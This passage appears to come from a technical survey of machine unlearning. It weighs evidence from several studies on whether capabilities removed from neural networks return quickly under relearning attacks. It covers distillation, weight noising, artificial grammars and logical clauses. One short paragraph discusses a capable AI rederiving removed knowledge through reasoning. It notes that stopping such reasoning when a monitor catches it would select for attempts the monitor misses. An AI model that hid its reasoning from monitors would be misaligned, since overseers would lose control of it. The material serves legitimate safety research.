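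They had each model generate 128 images and used a separate classifier to count those in the forgotten category. They then divided the change in the unlearned model's count by the change in the reference model's count. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model regained more.

| Unlearning method | MNIST, digit 1 | CelebA, male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Feature unlearning | 0.26 | 1.44 |
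| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |

Gradient ascent ruined the generator and left its images unrecognisable, so its zero is not a sign of successful forgetting. The other networks in the table still produced good images. On MNIST, they regained less than a third as much as the reference model. On CelebA, they regained a third to a half more than it did, so the reference model's gain still accounts for 65% to 75% of theirs.

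The ratios also show how large the changes were. Each check used 128 images, and the ratios match whole numbers of images only if the CelebA reference model gained about 70 male faces and the unlearned models gained 93 to 107. Only about 29% of the original network's faces were male, or around 37 in 128, so all the models ended up producing far more male faces than the original had. Similarly, the MNIST reference model gained about 111 ones, although ones make up only about a ninth of the digits. Fifty training steps on 20 pictures of the same kind had made the generators produce mostly that kind of picture.

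The test therefore measures both how quickly a generator shifts towards new training examples and how much of its old ability returns. The excess on CelebA is still some evidence of residue, because a network that once learned to draw male faces should shift towards them more easily. But each figure comes from a single run, and suppression could again explain the slow relearning on MNIST.

### Can a class be rebuilt from the other classes?

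An image classifier's feature extractor turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its last layer divides the space of these lists into regions, one for each class. A network trained without pictures of deer can still learn features for legs, fur and grass from pictures of horses, dogs and frogs. It scores 0% on deer because its last layer has no region for them, even if its features could distinguish deer from everything else.

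A missing class is therefore harder to judge than a missing picture. The reference model's score before relearning is a good measure of how far a picture can be reconstructed, but for a class that score is always close to zero, and only further training can show how much the existing features make possible.

One attack in *Source-Free Class Relearning* tests this without pictures. It feeds random lists of numbers to the last layer and keeps the ones that the layer classifies most and least confidently. The most confident group keeps the labels the layer assigned, and the least confident group gets the label of the missing class. The attack then retrains only the last layer on both groups. The idea is that pictures of a missing class often fall near the borders between the other classes, so a new region there should include some of them. A second attack uses five real pictures of the missing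 class to work out last-layer weights for it.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on the missing CIFAR-10 class, averaged over all ten choices of that class. Negative Gradient+ works like gradient difference. DELETE masks the output for the forgotten class and trains the network to copy the original network's other outputs. Bad Teacher trains the network to copy a deliberately incompetent network on forgotten images and a competent one on the rest.

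| Network | Before either attack | After the attack without pictures | After the attack with five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0% | 32.7% | 10.5% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33.2% | 1.4% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0% | 23.1% | 1.8% |
| DELETE | 0% | 95.2% | 75.9% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 70.9% |

After an attack that used no pictures, the reference model correctly classified about a third of the pictures in a class it had never been trained on. A class can therefore be partly rebuilt from features of other classes. Networks treated with DELETE or Bad Teacher regained over 60 points more than the reference model, so most of their recovery must come from features that the original training on the missing class had shaped.

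Siddiqui and colleagues found that networks unlearned with SCRUB regained almost all of the forgotten individual pictures, but in this test with classes, SCRUB's network recovered no more than the reference model. This doesn't show that SCRUB erases classes, because the attack leaves the feature extractor unchanged and so can't repair damage to the earlier layers. Retraining the whole network might recover much more.

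The reference model's accuracy after the attack without pictures also varied by class, from 12% for cars to 54% for deer. A network that knows trucks should have most of the features it needs for cars, but it probably did badly on them because it confidently labels many cars as trucks, which puts them well inside the truck region and not near its border. Dogs and trucks also did worse than most classes, and each has a close relative in the collection. Cats did fairly well despite their similarity to dogs, so similarity between classes can't be the whole explanation. Still, the results suggest that closely related knowledge can supply the right features and yet make a new class harder to separate from an old one.

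With a larger network, ViT-B/16, five pictures were enough to bring the reference model to 84.6% on missing classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of 200 classes, compared with 88.0% for the original network. Some of that recovery may have been restoration too, so the result doesn't establish that a network can rebuild almost an entire class from other knowledge. A ViT-B/16 trained only on TinyImageNet's 100,000 small pictures would be very unlikely to score that high, so the network had probably trained on a larger collection first. TinyImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet, a common choice for such pretraining. If ImageNet was used here, the reference model had already seen the missing classes. The same doubt applies to the ViT-B/16 reference models that regained about 70% on missing classes from CIFAR-100. Leaving a class out of the last round of training produces a valid reference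 model only if the network hadn't already seen that class.

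## Models with the same behaviour and different training histories

Excess recovery is hard to interpret when the unlearned model and the reference model differ in adjacent knowledge or start from different scores. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) reduced both problems in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They took a model that had the unwanted capability, trained it to copy a reference model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, and then retrained both on the removed material.

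### Copying a model that never had the capability

The copying method, *distillation*, trains one network (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In ordinary training, a language model learns from the one token, a word or part of a word, that actually came next in the text. In distillation, the teacher supplies a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to reproduce them all. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

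D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero only if the two agree on every token. Developers mostly use distillation to make smaller models, but here the students were as large as their teacher.

The experiment compared three models:

- The *oracle*, which served as the reference model, never learned the unwanted capability.
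- The *pretrained student* first trained on everything and learned both capabilities. It then trained to copy the oracle's outputs.
- The *fresh student* started from random weights and trained to copy the same outputs.

Both students copied the oracle on the unwanted material too. After "7 × 8 =", the pretrained student would at first have put most of its probability on 56. If the oracle spread its probability over various wrong answers, the student had to learn to match that spread. By the end, both students' divergence from the oracle was close to zero. This is about the best behavioural result an unlearning method could aim for, since the oracle had never seen the unwanted material.

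Lee and colleagues did this in two settings, using scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability kept | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Capability removed | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Oracle's training | About 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens, an eighth of them addition and subtraction, the rest English |
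| Pretrained student's first training | About 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean | About 100 million tokens, a quarter of them arithmetic of all four kinds, the rest English |
| Relearning data | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens, a quarter of them multiplication and division, the rest English |

The English and Korean text came from large web collections. The arithmetic consisted of equations and short word problems, such as how many students can each have six cookies if there are 24. Multiplication and division used numbers from 1 to 20, and the divisions left no remainder.

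Relearning lasted 500 steps, with a test every five steps. The researchers repeated each run at ten learning rates and reported the best result at each test, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain why a model relearned slowly.

### How fast each model relearned

In both settings, the pretrained student recovered the removed capability quickly. Bruce Lee writes in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account of the project, that the oracle and the fresh student relearned it slowly and at roughly the same rate.

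The oracle still reached about 50% on multiplication and division under the strongest relearning, according to one of the researchers in the discussion of their forum post, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The model trained on all four operations had scored 86.75% before any unlearning. A student that returned to that score would finish only about 37 points ahead of the oracle, so more than half of its final accuracy could be explained without any earlier training in multiplication.

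This 50% doesn't show how much multiplication a model can work out from addition, because the oracle could have memorised many of the answers. With numbers up to 20, there are only 400 multiplications and about as many divisions. The relearning run contained nearly 1,900 arithmetic sequences, so even if each held one randomly chosen problem, the run would have covered about 90% of the possible problems. The comparison between the models is still fair, because all three relearned from the same data, but the test doesn't hold out items as Deeb and Roger's birthday test does.

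### What the matched outputs rule out

Before relearning, the three models were about equally good at English or addition and equally poor at Korean or multiplication. Any adjacent knowledge visible in their outputs was therefore about the same, so neither it nor their starting scores can explain why only one model relearned quickly. The remaining difference is what the earlier training had left in their weights.

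Korean is a fairly easy case for this argument, because it has little in common with English and few people would expect an English-only model to learn it quickly. Arithmetic is a stronger test, because multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition and division reverses multiplication. The oracle and the fresh student could already add, read numbers and interpret word problems, but they still learned much more slowly than the student that had once known how to multiply.

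However, what is adjacent for a person may not be adjacent for a network. The addition task used numbers from 1 to 50, which gives only 2,500 possible sums, and a network of 300 million parameters could memorise them all. A model that had memorised its sums would have no general procedure for adding that it could reuse for multiplication. The experiment shows that whatever knowledge of addition these models had was not enough. First checking that the oracle could add numbers outside its training range would have made the test stronger.

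The match between the outputs was also measured as an average over a large amount of text. Even with a divergence near zero, the pretrained student could still give the right Korean words a tiny extra probability, which relearning might amplify. The oracle never had this extra probability to pass on, so it would also be left over from the earlier training. This would weaken the claim that the behaviour was identical, but it would not support the adjacent knowledge explanation.

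### Unequal training

The models had also trained on different amounts and kinds of text. The oracle had not trained on any Korean text. The fresh student had processed Korean text during distillation, but had only learned to copy the oracle's uninformed predictions on it. These two relearned at about the same rate, so merely processing Korean text doesn't seem to have helped.

The pretrained student had trained for longer than the fresh student or the oracle. In the arithmetic setting, it had up to 1,000 steps of ordinary training followed by up to 1,000 steps of distillation, while the fresh student had only the distillation. Longer training could conceivably make a network learn anything faster. The language results give some reason to doubt this, because the fresh student had probably processed about twice as much text as the oracle and still relearned no faster.

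A better control would be a second English-only model, trained from different random weights and then distilled from the oracle for as long as the pretrained student was. It would have as much training as the pretrained student but no Korean to restore. In arithmetic, the researchers did balance the initial training. If the four operations were equally common, addition and subtraction made up an eighth of the data for both the oracle and the pretrained student, and the oracle had more English in place of multiplication and division.

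### Copying an unlearned model

A developer who wants to remove a capability normally has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and trained a randomly initialised student on its outputs, a method they call *Unlearn-and-Distill*. They made the teachers with gradient difference, RMU and *MaxEnt*, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the material to be forgotten.

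MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. A model that gave each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 12.45, so the outputs showed almost no knowledge of Korean. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

The students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as the oracle. Each student learned the knowledge its teacher displayed but did not inherit any of the teacher's weights. The teacher's fast recovery therefore can't be due to the displayed knowledge alone. This extends the earlier argument to a model that had gone through realistic unlearning.

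RMU was an exception in the arithmetic setting, where its student relearned quickly. The researchers attribute this to poor initial unlearning. In their trial runs, RMU couldn't remove multiplication and division without also removing much of the model's addition and subtraction.

| Teacher | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86.75% | 87.5% |
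| Gradient difference | 1.5% | 81.5% |
| MaxEnt | 1.25% | 79.5% |
| RMU, mildest run | 22.75% | 75.75% |
| RMU, stronger run | 2.5% | 44.25% |

Knowledge can also pass to a student through outputs that look harmless. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two towns. A developer who wants the student to learn about only one of them removes every sentence about the other town from the distillation data. Given the text "The company's data centre is in", the teacher will still assign some probability to both towns, and the student can learn both from those probabilities. Something similar may have happened when the researchers made a small model forget how to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it. The student was vulnerable to relearning, which they say wouldn't have happened if they had filtered the training data instead.

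The comparison with the oracle is better evidence than Unlearn-and-Distill because the oracle had no knowledge of Korean or multiplication that could leak into its outputs, while an unlearned teacher might still have some.

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee connects the success of fresh students with research on *subliminal learning*, in which a student could pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both had started from the same base model. When they share a starting point, a training step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's also moves its weights towards the teacher's. With a different starting point, training has to find another set of weights that produces those outputs, and nothing makes it rebuild structure that the outputs don't depend on.

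Distillation can at best make a model as hard to retrain as the oracle, so it doesn't prevent reconstruction. In the discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers accepts that a very capable system might also rederive removed knowledge by reasoning, but expects this to take longer and more explicit reasoning, which would be easier to monitor. Another participant replies that stopping such reasoning whenever a monitor catches it would select for attempts that the monitor misses.

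### Features that could outlast the mechanism

Lee sees the result as strong support for restoration. He writes that the machinery for the capability is still in the weights, and that the easiest way to relearn it is to reconnect the suppressed behaviour to that machinery. He acknowledges in a footnote that he has no formal argument for why this must be true.

He argues that a network learns weights that support many behaviours at once, rather than a separate module for each capability. If that is right, a weaker conclusion is also possible, that what survives may be only features that speed up relearning, rather than the mechanisms for Korean or multiplication. For example, a model that had learned Korean might still represent which word endings behave alike, and a model that had learned multiplication might still represent whether a number is a multiple of five.

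This is the best reply in defence of reconstruction, but it would make these features residue, so knowledge that nobody had targeted would no longer explain the fast return. The reply leaves open only the possibility that the model rebuilt the mechanism itself.

Comparing the two students also narrows down which features could explain the gap. The fresh student produced the same English as the pretrained student, so it must have had features good enough for English. Features that English and Korean both need are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless the pretrained student held them in a form that was easier to reuse. The main remaining candidates are features that the pretrained student had developed for Korean and no longer needed once it had learned to imitate the oracle.

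### Damaging the old weights by degrees

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how much of the old weights a student inherited. They took a model unlearned with MaxEnt and mixed its weights θ with random ones:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

N is a set of random weights like those in a new network, with zeros for the bias terms. The number α controls how much of the old weights the mixture replaces, and β scales the noise. The researchers then distilled the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged one until it had regained 95% of the original performance on the retained material or gone through the pretraining data once. They call the whole procedure Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO).

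They measured robustness by comparing performance P on the removed capability after relearning:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_oracle − P_unlearned)

If the undamaged unlearned model relearned to 90%, the oracle to 50% and the UNDO model to 70%, robustness would be (70 − 90)/(50 − 90) = 0.5. The damage and repair would have removed half of the unlearned model's lead over the oracle.

With β fixed at 0.1, larger values of α made both capabilities harder to relearn. For Korean, even α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect, and robustness rose roughly in line with the computation spent on repair. For multiplication and division, robustness improved meaningfully only at α = 0.55 and above. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as the oracle and used 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train from scratch.

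The change was gradual for Korean and late for arithmetic, but the two settings used different measures and models of different sizes, so this contrast may not reflect a difference in the underlying mechanisms. Loss on Korean text can change smoothly, whereas an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy can stay flat while the underlying calculation is already getting worse. The gradual change could come from many separate features fading away, but a single partly damaged mechanism could also produce a smooth curve. Similarly, the late change could come from one mechanism that works until it breaks or from a set of overlapping features.

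The damage to the weights is also less random than the experiment's name suggests. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the formula becomes 0.4θ + 0.06N, which mostly shrinks the old weights, preserving their relative sizes, and adds only a little noise. In the language setting, varying β from 0.05 to 1 mattered much less than varying α, so scrambling the old structure with noise doesn't seem to be the main reason for the added robustness.

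The longer repair is a likelier reason. Heavier damage requires more distillation, which rebuilds the weights only as far as needed to match the teacher's outputs, so nothing would maintain structure that serves only Korean. Since the amount of damage and the length of the repair increased together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Giving a lightly damaged model as many distillation steps as a heavily damaged one could do so.

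In either case, fast relearning depended on inheriting the old weights, and damaging those weights made relearning slower. But the damage affected features and mechanisms alike, so the experiment doesn't show which of them had survived.

The amount of computation required suggests that the residue was widespread. In the forum discussion, a commenter called the results underwhelming because even 50% robustness took about 30% of the computation for training from scratch. Lee now suspects that no method can robustly remove a capability from a finished model with little computation. He thinks sufficient damage is necessary but doesn't guarantee removal, so developers would still have to check that the capability doesn't return. These experiments show that one way of damaging weights takes a lot of computation. They don't rule out that targeting the relevant weights would take less, and several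 participants in the discussion thought that approach promising.

All the comparisons with an oracle used models with 100 or 300 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also found that UNDO slowed relearning on WMDP in Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, but they had no oracle for it and so could not repeat the test of matched behaviour. A larger model might contain more residue, but it would also have much more adjacent knowledge to rebuild a capability from, so the gap at 300 million parameters is a poor guide to the gap in a modern system.

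### Teaching a false multiplication table

Multiplication would allow a more direct test of whether features or a mechanism survived, because experimenters can teach a false version of it. They could train another model on the same problems with shuffled answers, so that, for example, 7 × 8 is always 91. This model would learn to read the problems and produce numbers in the right range, but it would not learn the true products. The experimenters would then train it to copy the oracle and retrain it on correct multiplication.

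If the model trained on a shuffled multiplication table relearned as fast as the pretrained student, features for handling numbers and problems would be enough to explain the student's speed. If it were as slow as the oracle, the student's speed would seem to depend on having learned real multiplication. Some doubt would remain, because a shuffled table has no pattern and the model might memorise it without developing the features that real multiplication encourages.

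Experimenters could resolve some of this doubt by training a linear probe, before relearning, to read the correct product from the pretrained student's activations, then testing the probe on held-out pairs of numbers. The same test on the oracle would show how well a probe does when the model has never learned to multiply. If the probe found 56 in the pretrained student's activations but not in the oracle's, while both models gave the same wrong answer to 7 × 8, at least part of the original calculation would still be running.

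## Small networks whose rules are known

Experimenters can check much more easily whether an old calculation is still running if they know exactly what the network has to calculate. Jain and colleagues knew this because they had compiled a counting program into a transformer. In three studies from 2026, researchers trained small networks on artificial data with known rules or features, so they could test separately whether a network still showed what it had learned and whether it still represented it internally.

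### A grammar with synonyms

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yilin Luo and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial language with several layers of rules. A miniature version could have these rules:

- S becomes P Q or Q R.
- P becomes "a b" or "c a".
- Q becomes "b d" or "d d".
- R becomes "a d" or "c c".

A writer starting from S might choose P Q, then "c a" for P and "b d" for Q, which gives the sentence "c a b d". No pair has two meanings, so a reader can always work back from the letters to the symbols. Both "a b" and "c a" mean P, so they are synonyms.

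The real grammar had 24 symbols and four levels of rules, with six ways to write each symbol at every level. Its sentences were 16 tokens long. Level 1 rules produce the tokens, and level 4 rules expand the root, which corresponds to S. Luo and colleagues trained a network of 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six ways to write each symbol at every level and fine-tuned the network for up to 10 million steps on sentences that followed the remaining rules. In the miniature version, P would then always appear as "a b". Fine-tuning added no extra penalty for using a deleted rule.

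To test generation, they let the network write sentences and counted how often it used a deleted rule at each level. This rate started at one half. To test representation, they took a sentence that used only kept rules and replaced one part with a deleted synonym, such as "c a" for "a b". They then compared the network's activations on the two versions:

q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)]

Here x is the sentence, x′ is the version with the synonym, ĥ is the standardised list of d activations, and E is the average over many sentences. If the network treats both pairs as P, q is close to 1. If it treats the deleted pair as something else, q falls towards its value for two different symbols.

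### Suppression long before loss

The network stopped generating deleted rules early in fine-tuning, starting at the bottom level. The time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of remaining ways to write a symbol. With k = 3, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below, so the root took about five times as long as level 1. Throughout this period q stayed close to 1, and it began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time at all three levels tested.

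In the long interval between, the network no longer wrote with the deleted rules but still used its knowledge of them. When Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sentence that contained deleted rules, it usually added a second half that fitted, written with the kept rules. This is better evidence of a surviving mechanism than a probe's result, because a probe can find information that a network has stopped using. Much later in fine-tuning, the second half often no longer fitted, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

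The two changes also had different causes. A steady push moves a weight by a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Random pushes partly cancel, so they move it by a distance proportional only to η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a change caused by a steady push happen in a third as many steps, and one caused by accumulated noise in a ninth as many. In runs at three learning rates, the timing of suppression matched the prediction for a steady push, and the timing of the loss of representations matched the prediction for noise.

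The researchers also tried a capped loss, which stops lowering a token's probability once it is already very low. The network's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. A strong enough pull towards the original weights preserved the representations for the whole run without making the network use the deleted rules again in its writing. So the old representations drifted away because nothing maintained them, not because the fine-tuning specifically targeted them.

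Luo and colleagues suggest that when a language model's forgotten capabilities are easy to recover, they have been suppressed but not yet lost. That is plausible for short unlearning runs, although many unlearning methods also train directly against the forget set, which the fine-tuning here did not do.

### Relearning from different starting points

To measure relearning, the researchers retrained the network on the full grammar and counted the steps until it used deleted rules 45% of the time at a given level (the full grammar uses them 50% of the time). They compared this count with the number of steps the same training took from random weights.

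| Level | Relearning started after suppression but before the representations decayed | Relearning started after the representations had decayed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (root) | Faster than from random weights | Faster |
| 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 2 | Faster | Slower |
| 1 (bottom) | Slower | Slower |

For the earlier starts, the advantage over random weights grew with the level. Restoration explains this well, because the network still had representations of the deleted rules.

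The result for late starts seems to count against reconstruction. The network could still write every symbol at every level in three ways, yet it relearned most of the deleted rules more slowly than a network with no prior knowledge learned them. If adjacent knowledge were enough to make relearning fast, the network should have relearned these rules quickly.

However, the kept rules may be poor adjacent knowledge. The grammar assigns pairs to symbols at random, so knowing that "a b" means P does not help in guessing that "c a" also means P. The kept rules can help only through context, as when a reader guesses an unfamiliar word from the rest of the sentence. In the full grammar, both the pair next to an unfamiliar pair and the rule that joins them are familiar only about a quarter of the time.

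Suppression is another likely reason for the delay. Relearning began to slow while a linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly, so the loss of representations can't be the only cause. A network with random weights also has an advantage at the bottom level. Of the 576 possible token pairs, 72 follow deleted rules, so a network that writes tokens at random produces a deleted pair about one time in eight, while the fine-tuned network hardly ever produces one.

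Very long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This may have happened here, since the network was fine-tuned for up to 10 million steps.

The root result suggests that the kept rules helped. From random weights, a network has to learn the lower levels before it can learn the higher ones, and from level 2 upwards each level takes roughly six times as long as the one below. A network that already has half the lower-level rules could skip much of this training. If undoing the suppression takes a similar number of steps at every level, the saving might exceed that number only at the root. This explanation is a guess based on a single random seed.

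The missing control is a network trained only on the kept rules from the start, for 11 million steps. It would have the same adjacent knowledge, a similar tendency to avoid the deleted pairs and about as much wear, but no residue. If it learned the deleted rules as slowly as the late-start network, earlier training on those rules would not be needed to explain the slow relearning. If it learned them faster, something left over from that earlier training probably interfered.

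The capped loss could help separate wear from suppression, because it limits how unlikely the deleted pairs become while the weights continue to drift. If a network fine-tuned with this loss also relearned slowly once its representations had decayed, deep suppression would be a much less likely explanation.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new random ones and left the other three levels unchanged. When they replaced the bottom level, the network's predictions became almost as bad as guessing, and it then had to relearn the levels one after another. It couldn't immediately use what it had learned about the three higher levels, because it could no longer interpret the tokens. Adjacent knowledge can speed up learning only if the network can connect it to the new material.

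### English as adjacent knowledge for French

The same study's bilingual experiment included the control that the grammar experiment lacked. Luo and colleagues trained a network of about 34 million parameters on English and French for 100,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on English alone for up to another 100,000. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning, the network stopped writing French. To measure its French representations, the researchers checked whether it still distinguished French sentences from the same sentences with their words shuffled. These representations began to deteriorate only after about step 100.

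They then trained the network on both languages again and measured how well it predicted French. They compared it with a network that had learned only English and with one that started from random weights.

- When relearning started at step 100 of the English-only phase, French returned almost immediately to its original level.
- When relearning started at step 1,000 or later, it took much longer, almost as long as for the network that had never learned French.
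- The English-only network still learned French faster than the one with random weights.

English was therefore useful adjacent knowledge, but it did not produce the almost immediate recovery. The excess recovery was large at step 100, but little of it remained from step 1,000 on, when the network's advantage over random weights was about what English alone could provide. The same network, trained in the same way, either restored French or learned it nearly afresh, depending on how long it had trained on English in between.

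This also weakens the case for wear, at least here. If the extra training on English had seriously damaged the network's ability to learn, the network should have been clearly slower than the English-only one. But the grammar experiment used different training settings and a much longer fine-tuning phase, so wear could still have mattered there.

A test that didn't involve relearning gave similar results. Before the French representations deteriorated, a relevant French passage helped the network predict the next sentence as much as an English passage did. By the end of fine-tuning, it helped almost as little as it helped a network that had never learned French. The researchers saw the same gap between suppression and loss with English and Turkish, which have much less in common than English and French. They also fine-tuned larger code-writing models to use a single formatting style, and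 there the gap appeared only in some cases.

Each language had only one fine-tuning run. The relearning data contained plenty of French, and the late-start network learned French from French text rather than working it out from English, although knowing English made the learning easier.

### Erasing one clause of a formula

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks so small that they could find a piece of knowledge by looking at the weights. Each network had two layers and received a list of true-or-false variables. It had to answer yes if at least one of several *clauses* was true, and a clause is true when all of its variables are. A formula with two short clauses might be

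(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)

The real formulas had four to eight clauses, each with four to eight variables. After training, some neurons had large positive weights on all the variables of a clause, so an experimenter could see which clauses a network had stored. Other neurons prevented false positives.

The researchers used three methods to erase a target of one or two clauses from each network. The first was gradient ascent. The second, called the *task vector* method, was to train a copy of the network to recognise the target more strongly, then subtract the resulting change from the original weights. The third was to train a student network, starting from random weights, to copy the original network using examples that left out the target.

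They then trained the erased networks only on the other clauses for up to 60 epochs. They counted a clause as recovered when the network accepted at least 80% of the examples that satisfied it. The table shows how many runs reached this threshold and the median number of epochs they needed.

| Erasure method | No variables in common between clauses | Some variables in common |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% (37 epochs) | 83% (25 epochs) |
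| Task vector | 83% (14 epochs) | 100% (6 epochs) |
| Distilled student | 0% | 6% (59 epochs) |

The networks are unlikely to have inferred the missing clause from the others. When clauses have no variables in common, someone who knew how the researchers had built the formula could find a single missing clause by elimination, because its variables are the ones left over. But the distilled student, which serves as a rough reference model, had learned the same remaining clauses and received the same training, and it never recovered the target.

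The direction of each clause's weights survived gradient ascent and task-vector erasure almost unchanged, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017 from the original. A distance of 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. The distilled student's distance was about 1, so it had learned a different arrangement of weights, like the fresh students of Lee and colleagues.

The student is an imperfect control because it was also harder to teach. When the training data covered all the clauses, including the target, the other networks recovered in about 10 epochs or fewer, but the student did not recover within 60. It needed 14 to 17 epochs when trained on the target alone. Since only a fraction of the mixed data concerned the target, 60 epochs may have been too few. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student's new arrangement had little room for another clause.

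### Movement along the line of the erasure

Kodama and colleagues considered two ways unrelated training could restore a clause. The erasure might be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights, even a random one, would undo it. Or training on the other clauses might push the weights back towards their old values, because the network stores the clauses in overlapping features.

To choose between these, they looked at the weights connecting one neuron to the variables of one clause. Let d₀ be the difference between these weights before and after the erasure, and d_f the change during the later training. They split d_f into a part that runs along the line of d₀ and a part at right angles to it. The *parallel fraction* is

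‖d_f∥‖ / ‖d_f‖

where d_f∥ is the part along the line and the double bars mean length.

Suppose a clause has two variables and a neuron's weights for them are (5, 2). The erasure changes them to (1, 2), so it moves only the first weight. Later training could have any of these results:

| Weights after later training | Change from (1, 2) | Length of the change | Length along the line of the erasure | Parallel fraction |
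|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (4, 2) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (−2, 2) | (−3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, training has undone three-quarters of the erasure. In the third, it has moved the weights further from where they started. Both have a parallel fraction of 1, because the measure doesn't depend on which way along the line the weights moved.

After task-vector erasure and training on unrelated clauses, the average parallel fraction for the target was between 0.99 and 1.00. A random change would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight, so Kodama and colleagues have good grounds to reject random drift. The erased clause also returned in most of these runs, so the weights must often have moved back towards their old values.

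But the fraction was nearly as high, 0.96 to 0.99, for clauses that nobody had tried to erase. A simpler explanation may be that training tends to raise or lower the weights of all the variables in a clause together, because they have the same role. If the erasure and the later training both did this, the two changes would lie along almost the same line even if the training was not reversing anything. The results for gradient ascent are more specific to the target. When clauses shared variables, the fraction was 0.98 for the target and about 0.8 for the others.

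A useful control would be to give the original network, before any erasure, the same training on the other clauses. If its weights moved along the same line, a high parallel fraction would reflect how these networks usually learn. Recording the direction of movement would also help.

### Higher output without recovery

The 80% criterion for the logical clauses counts only correct acceptances, so a network could also meet it by becoming more likely to accept any input. This explanation is less likely because the same training did not make the distilled student accept the target. But *Hidden not Deleted* gives an example in which a returning output is completely misleading.

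Akash Samanta and colleagues trained networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features. They placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one axis, and trained the output for B to stay near zero. For example, if B alone adds 0.4 to that output's internal score, A alone subtracts 0.4, and the bias is −1, then the score is −0.6 for B and −1.4 for A. The output unit turns every negative score into zero, so it outputs zero in both cases.

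Raising the bias to −0.2 would give 0.2 for B and still 0 for A. Taking the absolute value of the original scores would instead give 0.6 for B and 1.4 for A, so the output for B would respond more strongly to A than to B. The researchers compared the two interventions in 100 networks. They scored each network by how often an input with B received a higher output than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Restoring the old bias raised the score from 0.505 to 0.815, while taking the absolute value lowered it to 0.159. Both interventions made the output larger, but only restoring the bias brought back the ability to detect B. A relearning test therefore needs examples without the forgotten feature as well as examples with it.

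The same study shows that training on retained material can weaken a suppressed feature instead of restoring it. In the networks with suppressed B outputs, the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs for 5,000 steps and let the compression layer change. The length of B's vector in that layer fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, but the vector didn't change when they set B to zero in every input. B was independent of the other features, so its presence in the input only disturbed their reconstruction.

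In a simplified model, the average error on the retained features is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where v is B's vector, σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the retained outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks v in the directions that disturb those outputs and leaves it alone in any direction that doesn't affect them.

This is the opposite of what happened with the logical clauses, where training on retained material often brought the target back. The effect seems to depend on whether the old structure helps or interferes with the retained task. In the bias experiment, the compression layer was frozen, so it could not lose B. When the researchers let that layer train at full speed during suppression, restoring the old bias no longer helped, and the detection score was 0.501.

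Even the shrunken vector had not completely disappeared. After the training on the other outputs, a linear probe detected B hardly better than chance, at 0.508, but a more flexible probe made of decision trees scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the activations lowered the tree probe's score to 0.506, so what remained was very faint. This result also limits what the grammar experiment can show about deletion, because Luo and colleagues used a similarity measure and linear probes. A more flexible probe might still have found traces of the deleted rules in the late-start network, though they did little to speed up relearning.

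### Rules that other rules don't imply

Except for the bilingual network, these artificial networks had little adjacent knowledge from which to rebuild anything. The grammar assigned its pairs at random, the clauses were arbitrary, and feature B was independent of the others. As with random birthdays, this makes restoration easier to recognise but limits reconstruction.

A small change to the grammar could make it a better test of reconstruction. Suppose that reversing a pair never changed its meaning, so that "a b" and "b a" both meant P. Experimenters could delete the reversed pairs for some symbols and keep them for the others. A reference network trained without the deleted pairs might still generalize to them, especially after a little training on other reversed pairs. Experimenters could then compare its representations of the deleted pairs with those of a network that had learned them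 before the deletion.

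## Biology models trained without the hazardous material

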